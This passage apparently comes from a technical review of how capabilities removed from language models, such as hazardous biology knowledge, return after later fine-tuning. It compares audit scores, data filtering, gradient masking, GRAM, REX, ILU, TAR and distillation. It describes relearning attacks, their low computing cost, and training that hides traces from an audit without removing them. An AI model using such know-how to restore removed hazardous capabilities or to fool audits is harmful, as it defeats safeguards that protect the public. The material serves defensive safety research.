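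The researchers tested FRAG on TOFU with two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete a forgotten answer word for word from only its opening. Across 30 altered models, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

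FRAG might have done well only because it favours a pruning method that the same researchers built on the same principle, so they left out the six models made with that method. For the remaining models, they reported −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

Even so, these figures are poor evidence about benign training, because the later training included the forgotten answers. Those answers activate the inputs that must be inactive for the gradient argument to hold.

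The reported −0.74 also doesn't match the values that *Distance Is Not Enough* lists for individual models. Ranking the same 24 models by their listed scores and recovery gives a correlation of only about −0.3 for FRAG, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. The same calculation for distance does reproduce the reported −0.10. FRAG still correlates more strongly with recovery than distance does, but by much less than reported. For training on retained authors alone, the benign case, the listed values give about +0.1, or practically no relation.

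FRAG mainly detects the difference between two kinds of removal. Pruning sets a small share of the weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU are dense methods, which change a great many weights slightly. Every pruned model on the list scores more than ten times as high as any dense one. The researchers acknowledge that FRAG separates these groups much better than it ranks the dense methods among themselves. Among the 18 dense models, the listed values again give a correlation of about +0.1. Extraction strength rose by an average of 0.67 in the RMU versions and 0.20 in the NPO versions, but RMU's FRAG scores were, if anything, slightly higher, so FRAG would not have helped a developer choose between the two.

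FRAG is at least quick to calculate. It took 25 seconds for the smaller Llama model, while even the shortest later training run took about half an hour.

### Removal by pruning

Forget-Retain Pruning uses the score to remove a capability. Within each row of a layer's weights, it ranks the weights by F, by R and by size. It then combines the three ranks in a way that favours large weights that matter for the forget set and penalises those that matter for the retain set. In the main setting, it deletes the top 3%.

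On Qwen2.5-14B, pruning removed cybersecurity capability more durably than RMU but left the model with less general knowledge. Pruning lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and further training on retained text left it at 41.7%. RMU lowered the score only to 47.9%, and the same training raised it back to 55.2%. Pruning also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the further training restored it only to 70.7%, compared with 79.1% for the RMU model.

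General damage can't account for all of the benefit. On TOFU, pruned models recovered between 1.9 and 4.9 times less than RMU models that had kept about the same general ability. But after ten passes through data that included the forgotten answers, extraction strength had risen from 0.06 to 0.75 in the pruned model and to nearly 1 in the RMU model. A retain-only model reached 0.37 on the same data, so a good part of the pruned model's rise was new learning.

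### Changes that later training reverses first

Activations may also explain fragility. Across different texts, a model's activations vary widely along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and orders them by variance. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* to track the activations of Llama-3.1-8B through unlearning and later training.

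Gradient ascent mostly moved the activations along the few dominant directions. Later training often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions. Their theory gives the share reversed along direction k after T steps as

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 95% of the change along the first, the formula gives only about 3% for the second.

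A forecaster could measure beforehand how much of a removal lies along the dominant directions, and expect later training to undo that part first. But the theory assumes that the later training data varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set. That is a safe assumption for the tests by Xiao and colleagues, who retrained their models on four-fifths of the removed facts. It may not hold for training on recipes or maths problems.

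### Reading forgotten names inside the model

Other researchers look for the removed knowledge itself. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced J-Access, which tests whether a removed name can still be found inside a model that no longer writes it.

The auditor asks the altered model questions that point to one of TOFU's invented authors without giving the name, and keeps only the questions that the model answers without the name. For each of these, the auditor takes the activations h from a range of middle and later layers and translates them into words. The part of the model that normally turns activations into words expects them in the form they have at the end of the network, so the auditor first applies a correction:

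z = W_U · Norm( J h )

J is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change to the activations at this layer would, on average over ordinary text, affect the activations near the end of the model. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W_U is the table that converts activations into a score for every token. The question counts as a hit if part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions examined.

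Some names will appear by chance, and even the original model won't produce a hit for every question. The auditor therefore puts the same questions to the original and retain-only models and calculates

J-Access = (A_alt − A_ret) / (A_orig − A_ret)

where each A is a model's share of hits. If the shares were 40% for the altered model, 10% for the retain-only model and 60% for the original, J-Access would be 30/50 = 0.6. A score of 0 matches the retain-only model, and a score of 1 means that the name is as easy to find as it was before the removal.

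Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly available models made with eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them, forgotten names appeared more often than in the retain-only model, and the difference was statistically significant in 73% after correcting for the number of tests. The median score was 0.69, where 1.00 means that unlearning did nothing to hide the names from the audit. Of the two methods that train a model to answer "I don't know", one had a median of 1.00 and the other 0.59. The median for NPO was 0.00.

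Several checks suggest that the audit detects real traces of the unlearned authors. The signal was stronger for them than for matched decoys, and it was absent for similar authors the models had never seen. It also stayed stable when the researchers recalculated J for the altered models, whose activations unlearning might have shifted.

J-Access also agreed fairly well with a test from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They copy activations into the original model, first from the altered model and then from the retain-only model, which lacks the removed knowledge, and measure how much each lowers the log-probability of the right answer. If the altered model's activations lower it by 0.5 at some layer and the retain-only model's lower it by 2.0, the removal has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. A weighted average over the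 layers gives a depth score from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for complete erasure.

Lee and colleagues tested the depth score on 60 models, half of them trained on the forgotten authors. In a random pair with one model of each kind, the score could be used to tell which was which 97% of the time. Across altered models, the score's correlation with J-Access was −0.72. A negative correlation is expected because a deeper removal should leave fewer names to find.

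### From traces to recovery

To test whether such traces predict recovery, Song and colleagues sampled models from every method, with different levels of forgetting. They fine-tuned each one on questions and answers about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the others. They also gave a retain-only model the same training and subtracted its gains from each model's.

The rank correlation between J-Access and the share of answers that came back was +0.35. It was +0.33 after adjusting for differences in forgetting and general ability, and +0.45 when comparing only models made with the same method. A broader version of the audit, which also looked for words from the answers, reached +0.71 in the same within-method comparison. The speed of recovery was easier to predict than its extent, with a correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps to recovery, so models with more accessible names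 tended to recover sooner.

A correlation of 0.35 is modest, since it accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks. The correlation fell to 0.18 among models that scored well on TOFU's own test of forgetting. Developers are likely to release only models that pass such a test, so the audit was weakest on the models for which they would most need it.

The audit could not predict which facts would come back. The test version the researchers had fixed in advance correctly ranked an answer that returned against one that did not 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability the model gave to the right answer before training did slightly better, at 58.2%. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, that training on a few authors reopens it, and that the course of that training determines which other facts return.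 The stock phrases in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* are a simple example of such a route.

### Training against the audit

If a low J-Access score goes with less recovery, a developer might try to lower the score during unlearning. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for accessible names, at two strengths with three random seeds per setting. The table gives the averages, along with two versions of gradient difference that they did not train against the audit.

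| Altered model | J-Access | Depth score | Share of answers that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Weaker penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
| Stronger penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Gradient difference, deep removal | 0.09 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Gradient difference, shallow removal | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more of the forgotten answers came back. The depth score barely changed, which suggests that training had made the names undetectable to the audit without removing them. By contrast, of the two versions of gradient difference, the one with the lower J-Access score recovered far less.

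A developer could cause the same problem even without a penalty by producing many altered models and releasing the one with the best score, since some would score well by hiding the names. It would be safer to choose the model by other means and keep the audit for a final check. The depth score might be a useful second check, but nobody has shown that it would stay reliable if models were trained against it, either.

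### Collapse that looks like resistance

A model that has lost its general abilities can seem very resistant to regrowth. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to separate this case from a targeted removal. For each weight, they calculate the Fisher information, the average squared gradient that Task2Vec also uses, before and after the removal. The shift on a body of text is

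shift = |F_before − F_after| / |F_before|

where each F is the list of these values for all the weights examined. They measure the shift on the forget set, on neighbouring subjects and on general text. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, TRIAGE treats the removal as having done nothing. If general text shifts at least three-quarters as much as the more affected of the other two, the removal counts as globally destructive. The remaining removals fall into two classes, according to whether the forget set or the neighbouring subjects shifted more.

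They then trained altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows average scores on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.0%. DPO is related to NPO, and Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Method | Shift on forget set | Shift on neighbouring subjects | Shift on general text | WMDP after removal | WMDP after training |
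|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 26.3 | 56.5 |
| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 40.3 | 56.2 |
| SimNPO | 6.6% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 38.8 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 25.7 | 25.7 |

The last two models regained nothing because they had collapsed, as their large shifts on general text show. Both also scored near chance on MMLU, so an ordinary test of general knowledge would have revealed the collapse too.

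Across 11 models, including three that unlearning barely affected, the shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the number of points regained. This correlation is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because the first five models in the table all regained nearly everything they had lost, so the points regained depended on how much each method had removed. Among those five, DPO had the largest shift on the forget set and the smallest recovery.

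The classes were also less reliable on other models. TRIAGE classed gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B as globally destructive, yet the model regained 17 points. It classed Adaptive-RMU on Qwen3-32B as having no effect, although the method lowered the biology score by 7 points. The full evaluation also takes two to three hours for each of the smaller models, while the later training on 50 documents needs only about 65 steps, so a developer could run the training and look at the result instead.

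Slow learning is a milder form of the same problem. *Not All Change Is Damage* followed three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B through the same 891 steps of harmless training on news classification, and they learned the new task at different speeds. A model that learns everything slowly may also be slow to regain what it lost. A measure that predicts steps to recovery, as J-Access does, might therefore partly be measuring how slowly the model learns in general.

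### Knowledge that shows up in repeated answers

A forecaster without access to the weights can still ask the model the same question many times, with the model set to draw answers at random according to their probabilities rather than give the most probable one, as it normally does. A right answer that appears only occasionally is a sign of latent knowledge.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested whether this sign predicts what fine-tuning will teach. The facts were the codes that biomedical catalogues give to terms, such as GO:0005634 for the cell nucleus in the Gene Ontology. Before training, they asked Llama-3.1-8B for each code 50 times and counted the code as latent knowledge if the model gave it at least once. When they trained the model on 800 terms from another catalogue, it needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data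 to learn a latent code and 11.4 to learn any other code.

A second experiment is a closer parallel to regrowth. The model was trained on 400 Gene Ontology terms and tested on 379 others that it had got wrong. Over 20 passes, it began to get 22 of those 379 right, although their codes were not in the training data. At any point in the training, the model was about 14 times as likely to start getting a term right if it had latent knowledge of that term, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 4 to 43). A term counted if the model got it right after any one of the 20 passes, so a borderline answer had many chances to succeed.

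This model had not had anything removed, and the method may work less well after unlearning. In an ordinary model, some facts are much stronger than others because they appeared more often in pretraining. Unlearning lowers the probability of all the targeted answers, which could hide those differences. This might explain why the answer's probability was such a poor predictor for individual facts in the models that Song and colleagues tested.

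A model's loss on the removed material may help predict regrowth even after the model stops giving the right answers. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to remove rules of an invented grammar, it soon stopped using them, but its loss on text that followed those rules kept rising as fine-tuning continued. After longer fine-tuning, the model needed more steps of retraining on the full grammar to start using the rules again. Two altered models with equally low test scores could therefore differ in how soon they recover, and comparing their losses on the forget set is an easy way to look for such a difference.

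### The missing dataset

None of these scores, as their inventors use them, takes the customer's dataset into account. An altered model would get the same J-Access score whether the customer planned to train it on recipes or microbiology lectures.

A single score per model can rank the models in only one order, but the most fragile model may not always be the same one. RMU was more fragile than NPO in Jin and colleagues' biology tests but less fragile in Tian and Zhou's. If the results differ because the training data differed, no score that ignores the data could predict both.

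The tests of these scores also provide little evidence about training on harmless data. The later training included forgotten answers in the main test of FRAG, data about other forgotten authors in the test of J-Access, and documents from the forget set in the test of TRIAGE. Siddiqui and colleagues used retained data alone, but only with images. When they replaced the retained images with new ones of the same kind, the networks recovered somewhat less.

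FRAG's formula compares how active each input is on the forget set and on the retain set. A forecaster could adapt it to a customer's dataset by substituting that dataset for the retain set. The score would then show whether the removal had changed weights that training on that dataset would leave unchanged. Computing it would take one more pass through a sample of the data. Nobody appears to have tried this. The gradient argument gives reason to expect that it should help, but also that FRAG should work best on retained data alone, where the listed results show almost no relation.

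## How the method of removal changes the forecast

A developer knows how it removed a capability, and that alone should change the forecast. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but restored nothing in the models trained on filtered data.

### Filtering before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms. The strict filter removed all flagged documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last 50 billion tokens, which included more specialised text, it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the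 computing used for training.

To test how hard the missing subject was to teach, the researchers trained the filtered models on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted all but one of the attacks better than every alternative did. For the harmless test, the researchers kept the same settings but replaced the hazardous text with Wikipedia articles and trained for more than 10,000 steps. The instruction training that undid most large removals in Jin and colleagues' biology tests used a similar amount of text.

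We can say why the Wikipedia text had no effect. A model's final weights depend on its pretraining data, its later training data and some random choices, such as the order of the examples. Let Y be an arbitrary fact, such as the year in which someone founded an institute. If neither dataset carries any information about Y, the weights can't either:

I( D_pre, D_later ; Y ) = 0  ⟹  I( θ_final ; Y ) = 0

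Training a model on recipes, however many, cannot restore a date that was filtered out of its pretraining data. This reasoning does not apply to an unlearned model, because its pretraining data included the date.

Real filters satisfy the condition only partly, because they miss some documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at the AI company Anthropic. The models' margin over chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, so they still did better than guessing. The AI company Scale reports that harmful knowledge may also persist in the hidden layers of biology models trained on filtered data, where common techniques can recover it.

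Most facts in virology are less arbitrary than dates, so a model trained on filtered data could still work out some of them from related biology. Wikipedia articles on general subjects are a weak test of this.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood both fine-tuning on hazardous text and a relevant passage in the prompt.

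### Filtering in protein models

Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, which mutations will damage a protein. They are small enough for researchers to pretrain many versions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, using filters that removed different sets of viral proteins from the data.

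Filtering worked better in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues scored predictions about mutations by their rank correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the filter had removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

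Fine-tuning the filtered models on the viral families that the filter had removed restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing bill was less than 80 dollars even for the largest model, but it rose with model size, so cost might become an obstacle for much bigger models. This targeted training shows how cheaply someone with the right data could teach the capability, but a customer with unrelated data would not do so by accident.

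By the same calculation, the resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' language models looks less impressive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those long fine-tuning runs on hazardous text cost about 50 dollars in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands, but argue that good hazardous text is harder to get than computing. That obstacle is small for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

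In an experiment closer to benign training, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This looks like a large recovery, since it closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning.

But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which finished 0.091 ahead of the filtered one. The reported figures imply a gap of about 0.116 beforehand, so the training closed only about a fifth of it. Most of the filtered model's gain was a general improvement at predicting mutations. That model had never seen the viral proteins, so even the part of its gain that narrowed the gap was probably new learning from related data. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so a difference this small could partly be chance.

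### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering gives the developer only one version of the model, so a developer that also wants to offer the full knowledge to, say, vaccine researchers has to pay for a second pretraining run. Alternatively, the developer can let the model learn everything but steer the hazardous knowledge into weights that can be deleted later.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the subject to be removed. On text labelled as belonging to that subject, the training program calculates the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for all the other weights:

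θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η ∇L

θ_other ← θ_other

The program switches the reserved weights off on some of the general text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All the weights train normally on everything else, including text with uncertain labels. Deleting the subject then means setting the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After the deletion, they trained the model on a mixture that was half biology. It needed 350 steps to get back to the biology loss of an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained with a strict filter. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50. These counts measure how quickly each model relearns biology from data that contains it. A model that relearns as slowly as a filtered one probably has little left for harmless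 data to restore, but the experiment didn't test this.

The same researchers also measured how much knowledge escaped into the weights that remain. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to be removed, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

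965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it. Leakage was low because the reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. This leakage measure is close to what a forecaster would want to know, which is the equivalent amount of hazardous data, and it is taken before any later training begins.

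*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, developed by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, adds a small module to every layer for each subject. The main model had 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run.

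Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the experiment with an 800-million-weight model, they were frozen for only about half of the virology batches. Training on the other half could store virology knowledge in the general weights, which are never deleted. Roland and colleagues allow this because it helps the model learn virology, although it separates that knowledge less cleanly from the rest.

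Roland and colleagues score how well a model predicts text on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. A score of 0.60 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. When half of the training data had no labels, filtering left the removed subjects at 0.85 and GRAM left them at 0.60. With full labels, the two methods did about equally well, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens from each removed subject. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method that they included for comparison.

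GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and relearning restored relatively less of the removed capability in the larger models. Part of that trend comes from the experiment's design, because the relearning data stayed the same size while the pretraining data grew. A forecaster most needs to know whether instruction training or reinforcement learning would strengthen the separation or weaken it, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

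### Moving knowledge that a model already has

Selective gradient masking and GRAM have to be in place when the model first learns the subject, whereas Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on a model that is already trained. REX depends on the mixture-of-experts design, in which a router chooses among small blocks of weights called experts.

The first step is to add new experts. For each existing expert i, Jin and colleagues count how often the router selects it for hazardous text and for general text, and take the difference:

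Δ_i = f_i(hazardous) − f_i(general)

An expert that handles 9% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones has a difference of 0.07. Heavy use alone doesn't raise the difference, so an expert that handles 10% of both has a difference of zero. In every layer, the method copies the eight experts with the largest differences. The copies become the removable experts, and the originals stay in the model with their weights scaled down to between 30% and 70% of their original size. This weakens their hazardous knowledge without ruining everything else they do.

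Training then separates the two kinds of knowledge. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and both update the router. While the model trains on general text, the router also cannot choose the new experts, so the model uses only the old ones, which gradually lose hazardous knowledge because nothing reinforces it.

Two penalties shape the routing. One applies when the new experts receive too little hazardous text or too much general text. The other pushes their routing scores on general text below the level needed for selection. In biology, the new experts' share of the routing weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27% before this training to 65–76% after it.

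Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts. On Intern-S2, this lowered the hazardous-biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, whereas deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%. The deletion therefore removes knowledge that had moved into the new experts, but much remains in the rest of the model. They apply a light round of RMU to target what remains. Finally, they reattach the deleted experts, do the instruction training, and delete the experts again just before delivery.

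The control experiment skipped the reattachment and applied the instruction training to the model after the deletion and cleanup. The table shows hazardous-biology scores at each stage.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Then cleaned with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Instruction training with experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
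| Instruction training without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Much less of the capability returned with the experts attached than after most large biology removals by the nine rival methods. The control started from the same weights and ended 9.6 to 20.2 points higher.

On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the control also finished almost exactly where deleting the experts had left the model before the RMU cleanup. Instruction training seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion, which would fit everything else we know about RMU on these two models. On Gemma 4, part of the cleanup survived.

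Jin and colleagues attribute the benefit of reattachment to the routing. Text related to the removed subject goes to the removable experts, so the updates it causes accumulate there and are removed with them. Another possible explanation is that the model can use its full knowledge while the experts are attached, so ordinary training has less damage to repair in the weights that remain. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations. The instruction data also contained no life-science material, so it is less clear what the experts would have absorbed.

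### Training before or after the final deletion

The good REX results come from cases where the later training happened before the final deletion. That order suits a developer that does its own instruction training. It could also suit a fine-tuning service, which could attach the experts while it runs a customer's job and delete them before serving the result.

It doesn't cover someone who downloads the public model and fine-tunes it without the removable experts. Releasing those experts would defeat the purpose, because reattaching them to Qwen3.5 raises its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The control is the nearest evidence. It kept between 35% and 51% of the removal, compared with 53% to 83% when the experts stayed attached. The same RMU cleanup applied directly to the original models, with no experts added or deleted, kept only 5% to 24%. So outsiders would probably restore much of the capability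 in a REX model by accident, but less than in a model given only the cleanup.

A forecast for a REX model therefore has to state who does the training and whether the deletion comes last.

### Unlearning that anticipates later training

Rephrasing the forget set and pruning guided by FRAG are meant to make unlearning more thorough. Other methods are designed on the assumption that someone will train the model again, and are meant to prepare it for that.

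Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to an existing unlearning method such as RMU or NPO. They call the result invariant unlearning, or ILU. It minimises

L_unlearn(θ) + λ ( ∂L_task(w · θ) / ∂w at w = 1 )²

L_task is the loss on an ordinary task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. The penalty is large if moving w slightly up or down would lower the task loss, and zero if the loss is level at w = 1. The hope is that a model that is stationary for an ordinary task during unlearning will not have to move back towards its old weights when someone later trains it on such tasks.

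The penalty covers only one direction out of billions, so it can't guarantee that later training won't undo the removal. ILU models learned new tasks about as well as others did, so their weights still moved, but in a different direction. After NPO, fine-tuning on maths moved the weights partly back along the path they took during unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41. With the penalty, the cosine was 0.09, so the movement was nearly at right angles to that path.

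Wang and colleagues used only one dataset, the GSM8K maths problems, for the penalty. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on six ordinary tasks: the same maths problems, sorting news articles by topic, judging whether film reviews were positive, working out what a pronoun refers to, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting duplicate questions. They trained on each task until accuracy levelled off. The table shows hazardous-knowledge scores, with the later score averaged over the six tasks and over three points during each run.

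| Original model | Method | Just after removal | During later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (64%) | RMU | 32% | 58% |
| | RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% |
| | NPO | 48% | 53% |
| | NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B (72%) | NPO | 27% | 39% |
| | NPO with ILU | 27% | 30% |
| | TAR | 28% | 30% |

For Zephyr-7B, the penalty raised the share of the RMU removal that survived later training from about a fifth to about nine-tenths. The two versions started from the same score and reached nearly the same average accuracy on the new tasks (82.4% and 82.3%), so slower learning can't explain the difference.

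The removal method affected the average score much more than the choice of task did. After RMU alone, the score was 58% or 59% for all six tasks, although film reviews and maths problems have little in common. With the penalty, it ranged from 33% to 38%. We should expect this pattern if the rebound force, which comes from the model's own distorted predictions, dominates. But all six tasks are far from biology, so they can't show whether training on a biology textbook would have raised the score more.

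These runs also help explain why two earlier results differ. Tian and Zhou's RMU version of Zephyr-7B barely changed after training on 500 Wikipedia samples, whereas Wang and colleagues trained until the model had mastered each task, which undid most of the removal. The amount of training seems to explain much of the difference, though the two teams also used different data and settings.

ILU does not erase the knowledge. One pass through 60 examples from the forget set raised the score of the RMU version with ILU from 32% to 46%. Jin and colleagues also object to this whole family of methods because the suppressed knowledge remains in the model's weights. The averages over three points in each run may also be lower than the score at the end, so they are not enough on their own to forecast a long run.

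### Flat regions and simulated attacks

Sharpness-aware unlearning looks for weights where the removal survives small changes in any direction:

minimise over θ the largest value of L_unlearn(θ + ε) for |ε| ≤ ρ

The training program finds the small change ε that damages the removal most, then adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. The limit ρ on the size of ε determines how large a change the removal is protected against.

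The sharpness-aware version of RMU worked better than ILU against a short relearning run. After training on the same 60 examples from the forget set, plain RMU went from 32% back to the original 64%, while the sharpness-aware version went from 34% to 40%. Wang and colleagues point out that the sharpness-aware method prepares the model specifically for such an attack, whereas ILU had used only maths problems.

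Longer training can move the weights out of the flat region. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested sharpness-aware unlearning on small language and arithmetic models, and its advantage shrank markedly under relearning runs of up to 500 steps. A forecaster could treat ρ, the region's radius, as a rough limit. If a customer's training is likely to move the weights much farther than ρ, the flat region gives little reason to expect the capability to stay removed.

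During the removal, tamper-resistant training (TAR) repeatedly simulates fine-tuning the model, checks how much of the capability came back, and changes the starting weights so that the next simulated attempt recovers less. In Wang and colleagues' test on the six ordinary tasks, TAR did as well as ILU, but it took 7,442 minutes (a little over five days), compared with about two hours for ILU and 15 minutes for plain NPO.

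Others have had less success with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and they cite two earlier evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. These findings are compatible with the good results on ordinary tasks. Attackers choose data to restore the capability, and a removal that fails against such data may still withstand training on film reviews. Forecasters who rely on TAR's reputation therefore need to check whether it comes from tests with attack data or ordinary data.

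### Distillation into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues began with an experiment that shows why a model's outputs are not enough for a forecast. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a retain-only model on English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the retain-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students gave almost the same outputs as the retain-only model in English and Korean.

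When all three models were then trained on Korean, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights was about as slow as the retain-only model. A parallel experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave the same result. Since the students behaved alike before this training, no test of their answers could have predicted which one would relearn faster.

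Developers rarely have a retain-only model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Students that started from random weights still relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the retain-only model. As with filtering, such a student can learn only what its training data contains, so it won't learn a fact that the teacher's outputs reliably omit. The benefit is smaller when the teacher is poor. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted one, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

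Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The damaged copy is then trained to imitate the unlearned model. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning the capability, but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute as that retraining.

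If the damage is light, the student's weights may move towards those of the model it imitates, which still stores the suppressed knowledge. This tends to happen when the two models have similar weights, and the same calculation explains how subliminal learning could restore a capability. A student with entirely new weights avoids this problem, which may be one reason why resistance grew with α.

On WMDP, Lee and colleagues shrank every weight of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter and then repaired the model. It relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, but scored 4.9 points lower on MMLU on average. They attribute the lower score to the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. These results come from relearning attacks, not from training on harmless data. A student model trained from scratch should withstand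 harmless data at least as well, because it has little stored knowledge to recover. This is less certain for a partly damaged model.

### What each method leaves behind

The removal method affects how much a developer's choice between two datasets matters. Almost any dataset might bring back a capability removed by ordinary unlearning. If the developer instead used filtering or distillation into a fresh model, they can focus on datasets close to the removed subject.

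| Method | What probably remains | Data that could bring the capability back | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning, such as RMU or NPO | Much of the knowledge, suppressed | Instructions, maths problems and other unrelated data | Many harmless datasets, with widely varying results |
| Filtered pretraining | Text the filter missed, and general knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Text on the removed subject; related text may teach part of it | Wikipedia text on language models; non-viral data on protein models |
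| Selective gradient masking | A small leak into the other weights | Text on the removed subject | Relearning, on models of up to 254 million weights |
| GRAM | Whatever the shared weights learned | Text on the removed subject; the effect of instruction training is unknown | Relearning, on models of up to 5 billion weights |
| REX, with experts attached until delivery | Knowledge that never moved, partly suppressed by RMU | Ordinary instructions, to a limited extent | One instruction mixture on three large models |
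| REX, with training after the deletion | The same, with no experts to protect it | Ordinary instructions, to a greater extent | The same mixture and models |
| ILU | Suppressed knowledge | A few examples of the removed material | Six harmless tasks on two models; short relearning |
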